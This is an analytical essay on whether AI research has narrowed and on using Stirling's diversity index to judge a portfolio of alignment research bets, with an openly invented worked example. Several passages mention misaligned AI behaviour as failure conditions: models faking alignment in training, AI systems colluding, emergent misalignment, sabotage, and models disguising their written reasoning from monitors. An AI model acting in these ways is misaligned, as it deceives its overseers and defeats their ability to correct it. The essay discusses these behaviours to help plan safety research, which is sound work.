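### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used the measure to study the whole field of AI research. They raised the lock-in argument for diversity, worrying that deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, might crowd out other approaches before anyone knew its full drawbacks.

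Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They identified AI papers by category and by characteristic terms, then used software to group the words in the abstracts into 750 topics. They removed 193 topics that were too common to be informative, along with others that were hard to interpret. They treated topics that often occurred in the same papers as close together, and calculated three measures of diversity, each in three versions.

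| Measure | What it used | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Topic shares | Rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017 |
| Weitzman's measure | Distances between topics | Generally rose and levelled off earlier, and more smoothly |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | Shares and distances | Almost the same as balance |

Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they used another definition of AI, another method of finding topics and an equal number of papers from each year, although some versions of Weitzman's measure gave different results. They call the results "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing". The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because diversity stopped increasing after a strong rise but did not clearly fall. Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity also matched closely, which suggests that the distances between topics had little effect on the trend,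 as in the studies of patents.

They also compared AI papers that had at least one author from a company with those that had none. Because the groups differed in size, they drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each, all from after 2015. The company group was less diverse on all nine versions of the measures. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, online recommendations and computing hardware, while other researchers did more work on health, ethics and law. The results compare companies with universities only indirectly, since 60 per cent of the company papers also had a university author.

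Evidence from individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, allowing for how much each one published. Companies were less diverse in eight of the nine basic estimates, but only two of the differences were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The researchers report a stronger effect after adding a separate term for each organisation. That result is hard to interpret because an organisation's status as a company does not change, so the model cannot separate it from the organisation's other fixed characteristics. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the least diverse organisations.

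These data end before language models came to dominate AI. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but by 2025 the number was 3,720 out of about 19,800, or 19 per cent.

Growth on this scale can narrow a field, depending on which topics lose share. Suppose a field has 25 equally different topics with 4 per cent each. If one grows to 19 per cent and the others shrink equally, the effective number of topics falls from 25 to about 16. If instead one topic started with 40 per cent and lost 15 points to language models, diversity would rise. Measuring the change would require every topic's share and the distances between topics.

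A topic's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers on it grows. The five conferences accepted about eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a topic whose share halved would still have about four times as many papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. This matters for protection against surprise because whether an approach remains usable may depend more on how many people still understand it than on the fraction of the field they make up.

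*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that AI research shifted between 2020 and 2025 towards safety, agents and systems that handle several kinds of data, while older topics such as neural machine translation levelled off or declined. This shift could have made the field either broader or narrower.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures diversity as the average distance between the key phrases of two papers. This is Rao's formula with every paper treated as a separate option, so it doesn't require choosing categories. Diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. The study describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

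In health and the life sciences, diversity appeared to fall sharply after 2022. Much of the fall came from standard phrases that describe a paper's format rather than its subject. Removing 105 of these phrases brought the trend much closer to the steady ones in physics and mathematics. Anyone using textual distance to measure narrowing should therefore check whether researchers have changed what they study or only how they write.

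### Do more diverse portfolios produce better research?

Rafols and Meyer wrote in 2009 that they knew of plenty of anecdotes, but no systematic evidence, that more interdisciplinary research was better. Noji's article is one such anecdote. Its diversity score was below average, but it provided some of the evidence that helped the biochemist Paul Boyer win a Nobel Prize the year it was published. The valuable step was connecting two literatures, which showed up in the article's coherence score but not in its diversity score.

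More systematic evidence comes from *Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (2015), in which Jian Wang, Bart Thijs and Wolfgang Glänzel measured the variety, balance and disparity of papers' references separately and compared papers within the same journals. Over 13 years, papers whose references had more variety or disparity received more citations, while those with more balance received fewer. Over the first three years, papers with more variety or disparity received fewer citations, and balance had no significant effect. A funder that judges projects after three years might therefore reject the kind of work that is cited more in the long run. The opposite result for balance is also a reason to report the three properties separately instead of only combining them in D.

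This study was observational, so the breadth of a paper's references may not have caused its success. Researchers with more talent or money may also choose broader topics. By contrast, Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics as a group but received about twice as many citations, even after allowing for subject and year. Companies' computing power and reputation could explain the extra citations, so this is equally weak evidence that narrowness helps.

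Neither result shows whether a diverse portfolio does better. A funder that supported physicists who cite only physics and biologists who cite only biology would have a diverse portfolio, even though every paper in it was narrow. Citations also measure other researchers' attention, whereas Stirling mainly wants diversity so that something useful remains when the leading approach fails.

Klinger and colleagues assume that diversity has this value instead of measuring it. They cite backpropagation, the method for adjusting the connections in a neural network, which had few practical uses for decades before it became central to deep learning. The example shows that a neglected line of research can become important, but people remember it because it succeeded, and it doesn't show how many neglected lines a funder would have to support to find one like it. Klinger and colleagues concede that some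 diversity may come from inertia, or from researchers who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

A more direct test would compare funders that had similar budgets but different diversity scores before an unexpected event, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and measure how quickly each funder's existing projects produced something useful. The budgets must be similar because larger organisations tend to have both more varied research and more results. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity rose with the number of papers in every version of their analysis of organisations.

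### Different words, same assumption

The main weakness of measuring disparity from publications is that projects can differ in their citations and wording but depend on the same assumption. In Alzheimer's research, some teams have developed antibodies to clear the protein amyloid from the brain, and others have developed drugs to block an enzyme that helps produce it. The first approach draws on immunology and the second on medicinal chemistry, so their papers use different methods and vocabulary. Both assume that amyloid drives the disease, and both could fail if it does not.

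Textual distance can also understate how much papers differ. Two papers with opposite conclusions about whether amyloid causes Alzheimer's will cite many of the same experiments and use the same terms, so the textual distance between them is small. But a funder who supported both sides would be protected if either turned out to be wrong.

Shared assumptions can reduce the chance that at least one project succeeds. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each with a 20 per cent chance of success if its main assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent if the projects rest on ten independent assumptions, but about 45 per cent if they all rest on the same one. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, and the textual distances between the projects could also be the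 same.

The diversity score can be misleading in the same way. Suppose five projects have equal funding and a textual disparity of 0.8 between every pair, so that D is 0.32, but four of them share an assumption that the fifth does not. An analyst could instead base disparity on that assumption, scoring pairs that share it 0 and other pairs 1. This would reduce D to 0.16 and the effective number of projects from about 2.8 to 1.5.

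AI research may have a similar problem. Khanbayov and Kurban found that language models had become one of the ten most common topics at each of the five conferences, including one on computer vision that had no papers on them before 2020. Papers on describing images and on translation may be far apart by topic but rely on the same kind of model. If that kind of model had a serious limitation, the distance between the topics would offer little protection.

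Citation and text data can still help find groups of researchers who rarely read one another, as they did for Noji's article. These groups may hold different assumptions, but someone has to check whether they do. Rafols recommends adding qualitative methods to maps of research because there are several legitimate ways to view the same portfolio.

A funder could return to Stirling's original approach of scoring options on attributes, and include each project's main assumptions among them. To identify those assumptions, it could ask applicants which claim, if false, would make their project fail. It could also ask a critic of the project, because researchers may not notice an assumption that everyone in their field shares. The funder also has to decide how broadly to state each assumption. "Alzheimer's has a biological cause" would group nearly all Alzheimer's projects together, while "amyloid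 causes Alzheimer's" would separate some from others.

In fields where a central assumption later proved false, researchers could check whether the textual distance between projects or the difference in their assumptions better predicted which projects failed together. The people identifying the assumptions would have to work from the original proposals without knowing the outcome.

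## Can the framework judge how diverse a set of alignment research bets is?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Funders support many lines of work, each a bet that a particular approach will help. No published study appears to have applied Stirling's formula to these bets, though Klinger and colleagues used it on AI research in general. The worked example below is therefore original, and its figures are invented.

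The field fits Stirling's description of ignorance in some respects. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that data on the behaviour of advanced AI are so scarce that "ignorance itself becomes a key variable". It recommends Bayesian or ensemble methods and scenario analysis of the worst cases. Stirling would accept these methods only for outcomes that somebody has thought of, and some failures come as a surprise. In 2025, researchers reported that training a language model on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws, made it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, include this "emergent misalignment" among seven general conditions under which alignment techniques may fail, but a list written in 2023 would probably have left it out.

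### Who works on what?

The most detailed public data come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It covers about 70 research agendas and, for many of them, estimates full-time staff, names the funders and explains how the work is supposed to help. The staff estimates could serve as shares. A funder would rather have shares of money, but the team does not collate public funding figures, according to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* page. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), was meant to show funders how much money each area already received, but says that "this proves to be hard".

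The table adds up the staff estimates for five broad bets.

| Bet | What it involves | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Adjusting a model according to ratings of its outputs | More than 500 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts | 10–100 |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model's network | About 380–930, over 14 agendas |
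| Scalable oversight | Helping people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check | 20–80, over four agendas |
| Theory | Proving results about how goal-directed systems behave and what could keep them aligned | 14–73, over eight agendas |

These totals are rough. They leave out some agendas, including debate (in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents). They also count some people more than once, because a person can appear under several agendas in the review. Two interpretability agendas have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. The figure for feedback training is a lower bound and covers teams at AI companies whose work also makes products more useful.

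Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent, and agent foundations' share fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent.

Theory lost almost all of its share without getting smaller. The percentages correspond to about six papers on agent foundations in 2020, when there were only 34 safety papers in total, and about eight in 2025. Interpretability grew from about 19 papers to about 420 over the same period. Counts of conference papers also exclude much of the theoretical work, because many theorists publish on online forums.

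### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a portfolio consists of these five bets, and a judge scores each on four yes-or-no attributes.

| Bet | Share | Reads written reasoning | Reads internal activations | Assumes present-day language models | Relies on an overseer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | 40% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
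| Interpretability | 25% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scalable oversight | 10% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematical theory of agents | 5% | No | No | No | No |

The disparity between two bets is the fraction of attributes on which they differ. Monitoring and interpretability differ on three of the four, so their disparity is 0.75, and they contribute 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0375 to D. Feedback training and scalable oversight have the same scores, so their disparity is zero. Adding up all ten pairs gives a D of 0.151, which converts to about 1.4 effective bets.

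Now suppose the funder moves ten percentage points from feedback training to either scalable oversight or theory. A second judge considers the same choice but adds a fifth attribute, "meant for systems more capable than their overseers", which they assign only to scalable oversight and theory.

| Portfolio | Simpson-Gini index | D, first judge | D, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 0.725 | 0.151 | 0.147 |
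| Ten points to scalable oversight | 0.765 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| Ten points to theory | 0.775 | 0.179 | 0.181 |

The Simpson-Gini index, which leaves out disparity, rises by similar amounts whether money moves to scalable oversight or to theory. The first judge gave scalable oversight the same scores as feedback training, so on those scores moving money to scalable oversight adds no diversity. On the second judge's scores, it adds some. Both judges find that moving money to theory adds more diversity, but they disagree about how much more.

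With yes-or-no attributes, D equals the average of q(1 − q) over all the attributes, where q is the share of the portfolio that has a given attribute. This is because two units drawn at random differ on that attribute with probability 2q(1 − q), and D is half the average difference between two units. Calculating D this way is quicker and also shows which attributes the gain comes from.

| Attribute | q, original | q(1 − q) | q, ten points to theory | q(1 − q) |
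|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads written reasoning | 20% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Reads internal activations | 25% | 0.1875 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Assumes present-day language models | 95% | 0.0475 | 85% | 0.1275 |
| Relies on an overseer's judgement | 70% | 0.21 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Average (D) | | 0.151 | | 0.179 |

Most of the gain comes from disparity. In the original portfolio, 95 per cent of the money goes to work based on the assumption that the systems that matter will resemble today's language models. That figure is easier to understand than D, and a funder could act on it without calculating anything else.

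A funder should not try to make D as large as possible. With the first judge's scores, D is highest (0.225) when monitoring gets 40 per cent of the portfolio, interpretability and theory get 30 per cent each, and feedback training gets nothing. Like the medium-sized power station, feedback training drops out because it lies between other options. Few funders would want to drop the most widely used technique for that reason, so the case for funding it has to rest on its performance score.

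D also barely changes when small approaches disappear, so it is a poor guide for someone who wants to preserve alternatives. At the low end of each staff estimate, with 500 people for feedback training, feedback training and interpretability have about 95 per cent of the staff between them. With the first judge's disparities, D is 0.128, and it would fall only to 0.123 if the other three approaches (monitoring, scalable oversight and theory) all disappeared. Lowering Stirling's exponent β from 1 to 0.5 gives small bets more weight, and the same loss then cuts the score from 0.46 to 0.25.

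The estimate of how many people work on feedback training also has a large effect on D, which falls from 0.128 to 0.070 if the number is 2,000 instead of 500. Better data on staff numbers would therefore help more than a longer debate about most of the attributes.

### What does each bet need to be true?

The first two attributes in the example describe what researchers look at. As with the Alzheimer's projects, the bets' assumptions are a better guide to whether they could fail together. For example, Arb Research writes that monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning staying faithful to how the model decides, and on training not teaching the model to disguise that reasoning. It lists *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* among the critiques. The attribute should therefore be "fails if written reasoning stops reflecting how the model decides".

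The new wording can change the scores. Some research on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of systems that may be trying to cause harm, also uses a system's written reasoning to catch sabotage. A funder that classified projects by name might think it had two independent safeguards when both depended on the same condition. Scalable oversight could have the same problem if the overseer judges a system by the steps the system writes down.

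The review's explanations of how each agenda is supposed to help are the best source of such conditions. For feedback training and related methods, it gives an unusually frank list of assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. An analyst could check which of these assumptions each of the other agendas also needs.

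Other fields in the review are less useful for this purpose. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address goal-directed systems' tendency to resist correction. These counts show which problems attract attention, but agendas that address the same problem can fail for different reasons. The review's "target case" field is more informative because it records whether an agenda is meant for average, pessimistic or worst-case conditions, and so whether its supporters expect it to work when AI systems actively deceive people.

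When attributes are worded as conditions, D can rise even as the funder becomes more exposed to a shared failure. Suppose the first judge decides that scalable oversight does depend on written reasoning. The share of the portfolio that would fail if written reasoning failed, q, rises from 20 to 30 per cent. D also rises, from 0.151 to 0.164, because q(1 − q) increases until q reaches one half. The formula counts this dependence as a new difference between scalable oversight and feedback training. A funder should therefore report each condition's q alongside D, and treat a rise in any q as bad news whatever happens to D.

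The second judge's attribute also needs care, because researchers intend scalable oversight to work on systems more capable than their overseers, but it may not. Dung and Mai think debate could fail if systems became too capable for a human judge to follow the argument. If the attribute is instead "fails when systems far surpass their overseers", and the answer is yes for both feedback training and scalable oversight, moving money between them again leaves D unchanged. The claim that scalable oversight adds diversity then depends on it working on such systems.

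Conditions that every bet shares are easy to overlook because they contribute nothing to D. For example, all five bets need AI developers to use the results. Adding that attribute would lower D from 0.151 to 0.121 but would not change the ranking of any portfolios, so an analyst might drop it as uninformative. Yet if developers don't use the results, the whole portfolio is useless. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers share another condition, reliance on automated metrics. If those metrics measure safety badly, most of the published evidence is affected, however different the topics.

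Research on language models gives another reason not to trust labels. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It concludes that counting companies or model families can overstate diversity, and that any measure of similarity should be checked against actual failures. This evidence is about models, not lines of research, but the same caution applies to a funder who counts teams, disciplines or techniques.

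### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai come closest to supplying the table that Stirling's method needs. They are interested in defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Since this works only if the safeguards do not all fail together, Dung and Mai judge whether each of seven techniques is vulnerable to each of seven conditions:

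- developers are unwilling to pay the extra cost of safety
- capabilities reach extreme levels or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- emergent misalignment occurs
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it
- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways

They do not calculate diversity, but it can be calculated from their judgements. Let the disparity between two techniques be the fraction of conditions on which they differ, with an "unclear" entry counting as half. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a capable model with a weaker supervisor) all take few resources to add to today's models. The last two have identical entries, and human feedback differs from them only in being safe from collusion. In equal shares, the three techniques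 have a D of 0.032, or about 1.07 effective techniques.

Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. An equal mix of debate and representation engineering has a D of 0.196, or about 1.65 effective techniques. These two techniques are therefore much more diverse than the other three. An equal mix of all seven techniques has only about 1.8 effective techniques. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

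Two techniques can have low disparity because they share strengths rather than weaknesses. In iterated amplification, a person divides a task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

| Pair | Disparity | Conditions that threaten both |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | 0 | 6 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 0.79 | 1 |
| Representation engineering and iterated amplification, from the table of judgements | 0.29 | 1 |
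| The same pair, from the written analysis | 0.29 | 2 |

The last two rows differ because Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe it as possibly prone to both in their text. The disparity is 0.29 either way, but using the text's description doubles the number of conditions that threaten both techniques. That number is the better measure of protection against joint failure.

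Electricity planners have not tested whether differences recorded for other reasons predict which options will be affected by the same surprise, but the same table allows a small version of that test. Emergent misalignment threatens four of the techniques: the two kinds of feedback training, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate. On the other six conditions, these four differ from one another by 0.21 on average, and from the three unaffected techniques by 0.67. The techniques that shared the new problem were therefore also similar on the other conditions.

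This is encouraging but weak evidence. Dung and Mai made all their judgements after the discovery, and call them exploratory and uncertain. The entries for emergent misalignment are also identical to those for the difficulty of checking tasks, so the conditions are far from independent. In a better test, researchers would record such a table now and later compare it with the next failure that nobody had listed.

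Safeguards also differ from research bets in that they have to work together in one system, while a funder can support approaches that no one could combine. Dung and Mai note that debate and iterated amplification assume a different training process from today's, and that fitting Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, into existing methods would take substantial research. Incompatible approaches are still useful as replacements. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, which is close to Stirling's reason for wanting diversity.

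### One funder or the whole field?

Nobody manages alignment research as a single portfolio. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) says that funding for the field comes from philanthropic foundations, government grants and AI companies' own budgets, with no common test of whether a project also makes AI more capable. The companies pay for most feedback training and would probably keep doing so whatever anyone else did, because it improves their products.

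As with the two specialised research funders, a foundation's own diversity can be a poor guide to the field's. Suppose the invented portfolio describes the whole field apart from one foundation, which will provide a tenth of the total funding. If the foundation divides its money in the same proportions as the rest of the field, its own D and the whole field's are both 0.151. If it spends everything on theory, its own D is zero but the field's rises to 0.170. This gain shrinks as other funders also move their money to theory.

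The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. The projects come from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and UK AISI says this range reflects its belief that progress in alignment needs many disciplines. Drawing on many disciplines is a reason to expect new ideas, but a mathematician and an economist can still make the same assumption about future AI systems.

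Open Philanthropy (2025), a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 research areas. It starred its favourites and set a high bar for some of the others. In Stirling's terms, the stars are performance scores, and the length of the list suggests the foundation was somewhat willing to spread money beyond the best-scoring areas. Neither funder gives a figure for how much expected performance it would sacrifice for breadth.

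Agendas can also share a weakness by relying on the same funder. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving as a supporter of more than a dozen agendas, from interpretability to mathematical learning theory. These agendas may have nothing in common scientifically, but a change in the foundation's strategy could hurt them all. An analyst who describes only the research will miss this shared risk.

### Is the diversity worth paying for?

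In the worked example, moving ten points to theory raises D by 0.0275 for the first judge. If the funder scores theory's performance 0.2 lower than feedback training's, the move also lowers average performance by 0.02. It is then worthwhile only if the diversity weight, δ, is above about 0.73 for the first judge or 0.59 for the second. The formula doesn't determine whether a funder should value diversity that much, though several arguments are relevant.

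The main reason to diversify despite the drawbacks is that techniques may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of others, even if it fails more often. For example, suppose the leading technique fails in 10 per cent of cases. A second technique also fails in 10 per cent of cases, but these include 80 per cent of the cases where the first fails, so they both fail in 8 per cent of cases. A third fails in 40 per cent of cases, independently of the first, so they both fail in only 4 per cent. The third technique is the better backup, although it is four times as likely to fail as the second. However, nobody can measure these percentages for systems that do not yet exist.

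Disagreement about the odds of success is another reason to spread money across several bets, which avoids staking everything on one contested estimate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on how hard it is to align powerful AI, and quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that making such systems broadly safe could be anything "from very easy to impossible".

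Diversity among alignment bets is most valuable between the extremes of that range, though, where some approaches work and others do not. If alignment is very easy, feedback training may be enough and the money spent on alternatives is largely wasted. If it is impossible, every bet fails. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a position near the impossible end, and calls for more scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of how else the money could be spent.

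Someone who takes the pessimistic view seriously should consider options outside alignment research. Michael Dickens's review of the wider field, commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 34 areas and finds that policy advocacy for putting safety measures into practice is neglected. Work on laws or on slowing development could still help if no alignment technique succeeded. The attributes in the worked example would not show this because they describe only technical methods. The choice of what belongs in the portfolio can therefore matter more than how the funder divides it.

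The strongest argument against spreading money across approaches is that the leading ones seem to be improving. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher's personal assessment, finds that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures. That finding supports giving current methods a high performance score. But the assessment also concludes that alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes. Measurements of today's models are also weak evidence about conditions that have not yet arisen.

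*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, in which case many preparations may not be ready. A theoretical programme that needs fifteen years is worth little if that forecast is right. Because experts disagree about the date, a funder could treat the time a bet needs as one of its attributes, and support some bets that would produce results early and some that need longer. The 2026 report recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, which is a different goal from diversity, since one good evaluation method might be useful in every scenario.

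Concentrating money on fewer bets also has benefits. Suppose a funder can pay for 36 years of researchers' time, and each bet needs 30 years to produce a usable method. Splitting the money equally between two bets would leave both unfinished. With 60 years of researchers' time, the funder could complete both. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single bet.

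This argument applies unevenly to alignment research. Feedback training has hundreds of staff, so losing ten people would probably do it little harm. Many theoretical agendas have one to ten people, and dividing a small grant among all of them could leave each too small to finish anything. A funder could reasonably support two or three properly and ignore the rest, especially if the agendas share assumptions.

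The special pleading that Stirling found in energy policy could easily reappear here. In the worked example, theory's contribution is high because it has none of the four attributes, and other approaches could score the same. Arb Research describes an agenda that studies how the human brain produces social and moral instincts in order to build something similar into future AI. The agenda has one to five staff and does not assume present-day language models. The judge could give it the same scores as theory, and diversity would then be no reason to prefer either.

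Funders also have to be able to stop funding an approach. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into understandable parts, after poor results on practical tasks. Arb Research still counted 50 to 100 people working on that family of methods. It could make sense to keep some of them in case the method proves useful on different models, but preserving expertise takes far fewer people than pursuing a leading approach.

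A funder who pays for diversity could ask applicants which assumption their project depends on, which larger bet would survive if that assumption failed, and what result would persuade them to give up. If they cannot name such a result, their agenda may still differ from the others, but they are asking for money that no evidence could redirect.
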